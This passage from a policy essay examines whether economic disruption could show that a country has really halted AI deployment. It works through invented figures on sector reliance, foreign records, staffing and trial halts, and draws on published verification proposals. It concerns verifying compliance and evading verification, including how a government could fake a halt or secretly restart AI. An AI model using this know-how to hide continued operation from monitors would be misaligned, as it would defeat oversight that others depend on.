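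A federal judge in California blocked the government's measures against Anthropic in March and ruled against most of them in August. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's separate designation of the company as a supply-chain risk. Anthropic asked for a rehearing, which the government was still opposing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Meanwhile, FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026) notes that press reports suggested parts of the government were using Anthropic's Mythos model.

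The episode is a limited guide to a national halt because one customer was replacing one supplier, and other AI companies were eager to take the work. In the most striking figure for lost productivity, an official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems. But the official blamed the Pentagon's own AI platform, which did not let staff build agents or connect the AI to their inboxes, so the gap does not measure the loss of Claude.

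### Harm in proportion to reliance

A real halt should do the most harm to the industries that relied most on AI. A government staging a halt would prefer to disrupt the industries that are easiest to disrupt or most visible to foreign journalists. The verifier can therefore use data from before anyone proposed a halt to rank industries by how much they relied on AI, then check whether the harm follows that ranking.

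In this invented example, the government fakes a halt by making trains late and sending call-centre staff home, while software companies secretly keep their AI.

| Sector | Share of work AI did before the halt | Fall in output, real halt | Fall in output, staged halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 40% | 13% | 2% |
| Call centres | 30% | 8% | 11% |
| Insurance | 20% | 7% | 3% |
| Shops | 10% | 2% | 7% |
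| Railways | 0% | 1% | 8% |

The average fall is 6.2% in both cases, so a verifier who looked only at the average could not tell them apart. But in the real halt, the more a sector relies on AI, the further it falls. Five sectors can be ranked in 120 different orders, so if harm were unrelated to reliance, this exact order would have a 1 in 120 chance of occurring.

The verifier can also measure how steeply harm rises with reliance by fitting a straight line. If *x* is a sector's reliance and *y* its fall in output, the slope is

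sum of (*x* − average *x*) × (*y* − average *y*) ÷ sum of (*x* − average *x*)².

For the real halt, the slope is 300 ÷ 1,000, or 0.30, so each extra 10 points of reliance adds 3 points of harm. For the staged halt, it is −0.08, so harm is almost unrelated to reliance. If each sector's figure has an independent standard error of 2.8 points, the slope has a standard error of about 0.09, and the two cases are easy to separate.

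A government that knew about the test could try to pass it without halting, but it would have to make its software companies lose about 13% of their output, and software is probably one of the industries it was cheating to protect. This brings the cost of faking a halt closer to the cost of a real one, and disruption can distinguish honest governments from cheating ones when those costs are similar.

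Bad data on reliance is a bigger worry. If the verifier's estimates are typically wrong by 10 points, random errors alone would shrink the expected slope in a real halt from 0.30 to about 0.20. Harm also spreads to organizations that use no AI, such as a railway that buys its timetabling software from a company that does.

Cushioning also flattens the slope, by an amount that depends on which sector the government protects. If reserve staff cut the call centres' loss from 8% to 1%, the slope falls only to 0.23. If a smaller model cuts the software industry's loss from 13% to 4%, the slope falls to 0.12, little more than one standard error above zero, and a real halt starts to look staged. If the government has declared that it is protecting software, the verifier can leave that sector out. The slope for the remaining four sectors is 0.26, with a larger standard error of about 0.13.

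### What foreign firms would record

A verifier can order companies in its own country, but not in the halting country, to hand over records. Those records should show a break on the date of the halt, and foreign customers, suppliers and rival providers would each record a different part of the disruption.

Suppose the halting country's AI companies sell $200 million of services a month to foreign customers and pay foreign data centres $50 million a month. After a real halt that covers exports, the customers' requests fail and their bills drop to zero. The data centres lose most of their $50 million, and rival providers pick up perhaps $120 million a month of the lost sales. If the government withdrew only domestic consumer services, the records of the customers, data centres and rivals would all look normal. If it staged a five-day blackout, the customers' logs would show when the service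 came back. A government can fake a lasting interruption only by giving up the foreign sales, in this case $2.4 billion a year.

The halting party might say that its halt never covered exports. The verifier should settle whether exports are covered before the halt, because the models keep running if foreign customers stay connected.

A rival's new business does not show that the original service has stopped. OpenAI announced its deal to supply the Pentagon's classified network on the evening of 27 February, the same day as the order against Anthropic. According to the BBC's sources, Claude remained in use there for another seven months. Someone who had seen only OpenAI's contract would have dated the switch far too early. Anthropic's own records might have narrowed the date, but its spokesman declined to comment to the BBC. In a national halt, the verifier would want records from customers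 who had lost the service as well as from the companies that gained their business.

Foreign firms may have their own reasons to mislead. A supplier, for example, may want to keep the halting country's business. But it would be much harder to get hundreds of firms to give the same wrong date than to get one to.

### Harm over time

How long the disruption lasts helps distinguish explanations that look identical on the first day. The figures in the table are invented. The real halt is the one from the blackout example, where 2 percentage points of the 12% loss are permanent and the rest fades. The second row adds reserve staff who offset three-quarters of the loss for 40 working days and then leave. It assumes that firms do nothing to adapt while the reserves are there.

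| Explanation | Loss on day 1 | Day 10 | Day 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real halt | 12% | 5.9% | 2.0% |
| Real halt with reserve staff for 40 days | 3% | 3% | 3.4% |
| Five-day blackout | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| One-day outage claimed as a halt | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Slump of 0.2% a month | 0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

A single day's figure is too noisy to tell most of these apart, so the verifier would have to average over a week or more around each date. By day 60, even the real halt's 2% is too small to detect reliably. The fade is still worth tracking, because a staged disruption tends to end abruptly when the government stops paying for it, while a real one shrinks unevenly as some firms adapt faster than others.

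The halt with reserve staff looks the most suspicious at first because the loss is only 3%. On day 41 the reserves leave and the loss jumps to 12%, because nobody has adapted to working without the AI. If the halting party tells the verifier in advance when its reserves will run out, queues that lengthen on that date are good evidence that the AI is off. A pretender could promise the same jump, but it would then have to stage a large disruption weeks into its deception, when it would rather the verifier had stopped looking.

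## How much weight the evidence can bear, and whether dependence helps

The more a country relies on AI, the more easily outsiders can tell when its AI is off. But greater reliance also makes its government less likely to halt AI and makes a halt more harmful. These drawbacks outweigh the easier verification, because inspectors can provide better evidence for far less than a disrupted economy costs.

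### Why dependence makes a halt easier to see

A verifier can detect a larger loss sooner. With the daily noise, 20-day baseline and four comparison countries from the earlier example, a verifier could detect a steady 12% fall after two working days and a 6% fall after 11. It could not detect a 3% fall however long the halt lasted, because the error from estimating the baseline over only 20 days doesn't shrink as the halt continues.

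Dependence on AI also adds witnesses to a fake halt. Verification researchers already count on the difficulty of keeping a large group quiet. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini. Suppose each person who knows of a deception has a 0.1% chance of revealing it in a given month, independently of the others. A secret shared by 287 people would then have a 75% chance of surviving the month. The chance falls to 29% with 1,254 people and about 1 in 22,000 with 10,000. If a government announced a halt and left the AI running, every employee whose chatbot still worked would know that the announcement was false.

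These extra witnesses know only about the services they use. If a government withdraws public AI but keeps its laboratories running, they can truthfully report that the services have stopped, and only people in the laboratories could expose the continuing work. Baker and colleagues warn that this group could shrink as AI takes over the work of building and running AI. So as dependence grows, a verifier may have more witnesses to the withdrawal of public services but fewer to secret laboratory work.

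A long pretence also costs more in a dependent country. If a real halt would leave output 2% lower for good, a government that imitated it faithfully would give up about 2% of its output every year. If the lasting loss were 6%, the imitation would cost three times as much. But the government bears this cost only if the verifier watches many industries. If the verifier watches only a few, the government can disrupt just those.

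### Why dependence makes an honest halt less likely

Above some level of dependence, even a government that fears its AI will decide that halting costs too much. A condition in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows how disruption could also prevent an agreement. The paper models a verified pause between a leading country and a following one. They can cooperate only if the monitoring needed to deter a secret breakout costs no more than either country gains from cooperating.

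Gan's pause stops capability research, so users keep their chatbots. In a deployment halt, disruption would reduce the gains that have to cover the monitoring. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each country gains 10 from cooperating and the monitoring costs 6, so the agreement works. If the halt also costs each economy 5, the remaining gain of 5 no longer covers the monitoring. The agreement could then work only if the disruption were such good evidence that the countries needed less monitoring.

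Accepting more economic disruption to get better evidence of a halt is a poor trade. The American economy produces roughly $30 trillion a year, so the earlier forecast of a 1.1% loss comes to about $1.3 billion per working day. Baker and colleagues counted $4.1 million in 2024 grants for research on hardware that could verify how chips are used, and expected another $2 million to $10 million for related work in 2025. One day's loss would be more than 90 times that total. Fitting monitors to millions of chips would cost much more than the research, but the disrupted economy would lose output every year. A government should therefore never choose a more disruptive halt for the sake of evidence.

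Dependence also increases the share of AI use that a country will want to exempt from a halt. Suppose a country that depends little on AI would exempt 10% of its use. Its AI use then triples, with much of the growth in hospitals, power grids and payment systems, and its government now wants to exempt half. If AI use was originally 1 unit, the part that a halt would stop has grown from 0.9 to 1.5 units, so the verifier has less than twice as much disruption to look for. The exempt part has grown from 0.1 to 1.5 units, which gives a cheat fifteen times as much legitimate AI traffic to hide in.

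Finally, a halt may do the most harm to the people it is meant to protect. In a country that depends heavily on AI, shutting down a dangerous system could delay operations, wages and benefit payments. A rival that treats long queues as proof of the halt can make this worse, because it gives the government a reason to let the queues grow and to withhold relief it would otherwise provide. Public anger at the queues would also push the government to end the halt early.

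### Backup staff make a halt safer and remove the evidence

A country with trained clerks, paper procedures and older software in reserve can switch off a dangerous model within hours. Its government will also agree to a halt sooner, because fewer people will suffer. But good backups could remove nearly all the disruption a verifier would look for. American workers' own estimates of the time AI saves them imply that losing it would reduce output by about 2.2% if nothing replaced it. If backups make up half of that loss, the remaining 1.1% is already hard to detect. If they make up 90%, the remaining 0.2% would be too small to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations in output.

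The verifier may not be worse off, though, because it also has some idea of how likely each government is to halt. In an example with invented numbers, one country is fragile and the other is resilient. A halt would do great damage in the fragile country, so the verifier gives its announcement only a 20% chance of being true. It then sees disruption that is four times as likely after a real halt as after a fake one, and its estimate rises to 50%. A halt would do little damage in the resilient country, so the verifier starts at 50%. It sees no disruption, which it would expect whether or not the halt is real, and its estimate falls to 47%. The verifier ends up about equally confident in both countries, but services have failed only in the fragile one.

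The starting belief of 50% is justified only if something deters the resilient country from falsely announcing a halt. Its government could claim to have halted and do nothing, and its economy would look the same as if the halt were real. Inspectors could deter this even though disruption can't reveal it. A government preparing for a possible halt should therefore build the backups and accept inspectors to replace the evidence that the backups remove.

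Inspectors could also check the shutdown machinery. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could confirm, among other things, that kill switches shut models down quickly. A government could test its reserve clerks in the same exercise, so a rival would know in advance how little disruption to expect from a halt.

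### When one rival depends on AI more than the other

Suppose a halt would cut output by 6% in one country and 3% in its rival. With the same noise and 20-day baseline, outsiders could detect the first country's halt in 11 working days but would never detect the second's. The more dependent country would lose twice the share of its output and still be unable to tell from output data whether its rival had halted. It would have good reason to demand more inspectors on the rival's territory than it accepted on its own, and the rival would have good reason to object to unequal terms.

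A country that depends little on AI probably still has a few industries that use it heavily, so a partial remedy is for the verifier to concentrate on those instead of comparing whole economies. This works only if the verifier knows which industries they are, and it would know much less about China's industries than about America's. Even if the two countries depended on AI equally, Chinese officials could check an American halt from public data much more easily than American officials could check a Chinese one.

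China also depends on American AI more than the United States depends on Chinese AI, which reduces the problem somewhat. An article in the newsletter ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese laboratories are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow closely. They learn from American models' answers, copy methods that American laboratories have already proven, and buy training data cheaply once it is a few months old. An American deployment halt would take away the models they learn from, so China would progress more slowly even if it secretly kept its own AI running.

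Gan's model includes the same effect. A follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, because copying gets less useful as the gap closes. American officials would therefore have some time to discover a false Chinese halt, even with weak evidence. The figures come from an illustrative scenario, and the catch-up time shrinks during the pause because both countries keep adding chips. After two years, the follower would need only 5.7 months. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months from the start.

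Displaced demand could also flow more in one direction than the other. According to ChinaTalk, if the United States merely slowed its laboratories, the revenue they lost would not necessarily go to Chinese ones. If that also held in a full halt, Chinese providers might gain few of the American users who had lost their AI. After a Chinese halt, many users would probably turn to "transfer stations", grey-market resellers that provide access to Claude through proxies abroad. Those customers would appear to Anthropic to be in other countries. A verifier might learn more from the resellers' prices, which a sudden rush of customers should push up.

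### Whether a restart would show

The disruption a country has already suffered does not commit it to continuing a halt. A government that has lost $100 billion of output will not get it back by staying halted, so its decision to continue depends only on the expected costs and benefits of the coming months. Past losses are evidence that the AI was off when they happened, but to detect a later restart, the verifier needs a sign that the AI is running again.

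Economic recovery is a weak sign of this. In the earlier example where output fell 12% on the first day and firms gradually adapted, a restart could restore only the loss that remained:

| Working days between halt and restart | Largest possible rebound |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5.9% |
| 20 | 3.4% |
| 60 | 2.0% |

A verifier with 60 days of data on each side of the restart could reliably detect only changes of about 2.9% or more, so it would probably miss a restart after 60 days. An economy would also recover during a real halt as people adapt, so a slow rebound is ambiguous. Baker and colleagues similarly doubt that outsiders could quickly tell whether an economic advance came from ordinary processes, permitted AI or forbidden AI.

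Comparing output with staff numbers is more promising. Take the insurer from the earlier example, whose 200 reserve clerks can sort 10,000 claims a day, or perhaps 11,000 with overtime. If the insurer starts settling 15,000 a day without hiring anyone, the verifier should ask who or what is sorting the rest. There might be an innocent explanation, such as a simpler claims form. A pretender could avoid the question by hiring clerks it doesn't need, but it would at least have to pay their wages. The method suits routine work with a known pace and would be much less useful for programming, where output per person varies widely.

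A restart confined to laboratories would change none of these figures, and that is where timing matters most. In Gan's example, an agreement holds only while each country has at least 6.9 months to respond to a secret advance. Detecting a 1.1% change in national output takes more than a year and a half of data, so by the time economic data showed the cheating, it might be too late for the other side to respond usefully.

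### What verification researchers rely on

The main reports on verifying AI agreements give little space to economic evidence. Most start from the chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would first locate a country's AI chips, then check that the chips had no spare hours for a forbidden training run, partly by repeating samples of the declared work on hardware that both sides trust. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, see promise in monitors placed elsewhere in a data centre, such as in its network equipment, and think engineers might design and install them within months. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, divide the field into approaches based on oversight, proof and infrastructure.

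Other proposals depend on people. AI Frontiers' inspectors would read company messages, work logs and code, and could question employees. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists whistleblower protection alongside hard-to-falsify audit trails. Three of the six "layers" in Baker and colleagues' report are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work.

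The same report contains the clearest mention of economic signs. Under open-source information, Baker and colleagues suggest that economic, scientific or military effects could reveal forbidden uses of AI. They count this among 15 supplementary mechanisms, which are too narrow or too easy to evade to settle any part of the question alone. They object that the effects might not appear until the forbidden AI had already caused harm or given its owner an unfair advantage. They are looking for unexplained gains in a country that is cheating, whereas a verifier watching for disruption is looking for losses in a country that is complying.

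*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) also proposes using economic data. Its ten methods include monitoring electricity, customs records and large financial transactions to find hidden data centres. As a precedent, it cites economists who compared China's reported growth with its energy consumption and suspected that the growth was exaggerated. AI Frontiers would add satellite images and electricity use as a precaution, but does not use economic disruption as evidence. Neither does MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter account of Scher and Thiergart's report.

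Part of the reason is that these reports concentrate on AI development, and the public doesn't use models that are still being developed. They have less on withdrawing AI from service, where economic signs would help most. Scher and Thiergart say that monitoring running models is critical to many policy goals but difficult, because it requires knowing about all of them. Disruption could help there, since a service still running in secret is still doing work for its customers.

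Harack and colleagues exclude agreements whose consequences anyone can quickly observe, because these need no verification regime. Withdrawing a popular chatbot nearly fits that description. A verifier mostly needs help with AI that the public never sees, and economic disruption reveals little about that.

### What is left for economic evidence to do

The most valuable remaining use of economic data is helping inspectors choose which firms to visit. Suppose 500 large firms were required to give up AI, 10 of them secretly still use it, and inspectors have time to visit 25. If they choose at random, they have about a 40% chance of visiting at least one of the 10. Now suppose economic data shows that 50 firms lost much less output than expected, and 6 of the 10 cheats are among them. Inspectors who visit 25 of those 50 have a 99% chance of finding at least one. The data makes the inspections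 much more effective even though 44 of the 50 firms it flags are not cheating.

An inspection is also a proportionate response to evidence this weak. Baker and colleagues propose that a verifier with ambiguous findings first ask for clarification, then investigate the suspicious organisations more closely, then ask for more intrusive access. In an extreme case, the verifier can demand that the other side turn off some or all of its AI chips during the investigation, at a potentially high economic cost. Economic signs could justify the first two steps. According to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, the two countries agreed on a channel for AI incidents in September, which they could use to ask for clarification.

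Disruption can also corroborate what inspectors find. If inspectors report that every declared data centre is idle, and software firms and insurers show the losses that a halt should cause, the two findings support each other. If the firms instead carry on at their usual speed, their AI may be running where inspectors at the declared sites could not have found it, perhaps in an undeclared data centre or abroad.

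The weight of the evidence is hardest to judge when a country refuses access. Outsiders might then have to rely mostly on economic signs, which they can collect without permission. AI Frontiers suggests that if either country refused or revoked access, the other could slow its AI by force, through export controls, sabotage of chip suppliers or cyberattacks on training. Economic evidence is too weak to justify that. In the earlier example, where the verifier was unsure how much the country depended on AI, its belief in the halt fell only from 50% to 31% when it saw no disruption. A government that retaliated on that evidence would have nearly a one in three chance of attacking a country that had halted.

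Economic disruption can't show whether a halt in military AI is real. In November 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how this will work. If either country took AI out of its targeting systems, this would not disrupt civilian businesses such as call centres.

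### A halt designed to be checked

Governments that expect to rely on economic evidence could borrow from arms control to design a halt that makes the evidence easier to interpret. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) perhaps the closest precedent for an agreement on AI, because of its detailed technical requirements and sophisticated verification. Wasil and colleagues would borrow two of START's practices, exchanging data and promising not to interfere with the other side's monitoring. In an AI halt, governments could promise not to interfere when foreigners send test requests, call customer support or buy translation.

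Before the halt, the two sides could exchange baseline data, such as daily figures for calls answered and claims settled, along with estimates of how much each industry relies on AI. Less noisy figures would help from the first day, and a longer baseline would help in a long halt. With 60 days of earlier data instead of 20, a verifier could detect a steady 3% fall after about 50 working days. But the exchange would show each government which of its rival's industries would suffer most from an attack on their software. A side faking its halt would also want to understate its dependence on AI, so that nobody expected much disruption. The verifier could check that side's estimates against foreign AI providers' bills.

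A published list of exempt services could limit their total computing power, which would leave less legitimate traffic in which to hide violations. But the list would also show saboteurs what to attack, and industries would lobby to be on it. If the government ran the exempt services from a few named data centres, inspectors could watch them closely, but an attack or power cut at one of those sites would disrupt hospitals and power grids at the same time.

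A five-day trial halt would replace some of the guesswork in the forecast with a measurement. At a loss of 1.1%, it would cost the United States about $6.6 billion, close to the $7 billion that one consultancy estimated for the Microsoft outage of November 2026. A government that was only pretending to halt could leave some AI running during the trial to make its economy look less dependent, so inspectors would need to be present at a sample of firms. Firms would also learn from the trial how to cope, so the real halt should cause less disruption. A government that saw the damage might also decide against the real halt.

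The verifier could choose the timing by drawing at random the order in which six industries lose their AI, one each week, and announcing each choice a day ahead. There are 720 possible orders, so a holiday, slump or outage would be very unlikely to disrupt the industries in the order drawn. Disruption that followed that order would be much better evidence than disruption after a single national switch-off, which could be caused by anything else that happened that week. But some industries would keep their AI for up to five weeks longer, which rules this method out in an emergency. The government would also have to exclude some dates, so that its rival could not, say, choose to disrupt airlines in the busiest week of the year.

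Once everything is off, the verifier could reverse the test by choosing an industry and a day to turn its AI back on. If the AI really was off, output should jump. If firms had secretly kept using it, the government could produce a jump only by having held the industry's output down the whole time, which would lose as much output as a real halt in that industry. But the test means running AI that the halt was supposed to stop, so it is acceptable only if an older model that both sides consider safe would raise output enough. With the noise assumed earlier, a one-day jump would have to be about 16% to stand out, which limits the test to industries that depend heavily on AI and have not yet learned to manage without it.
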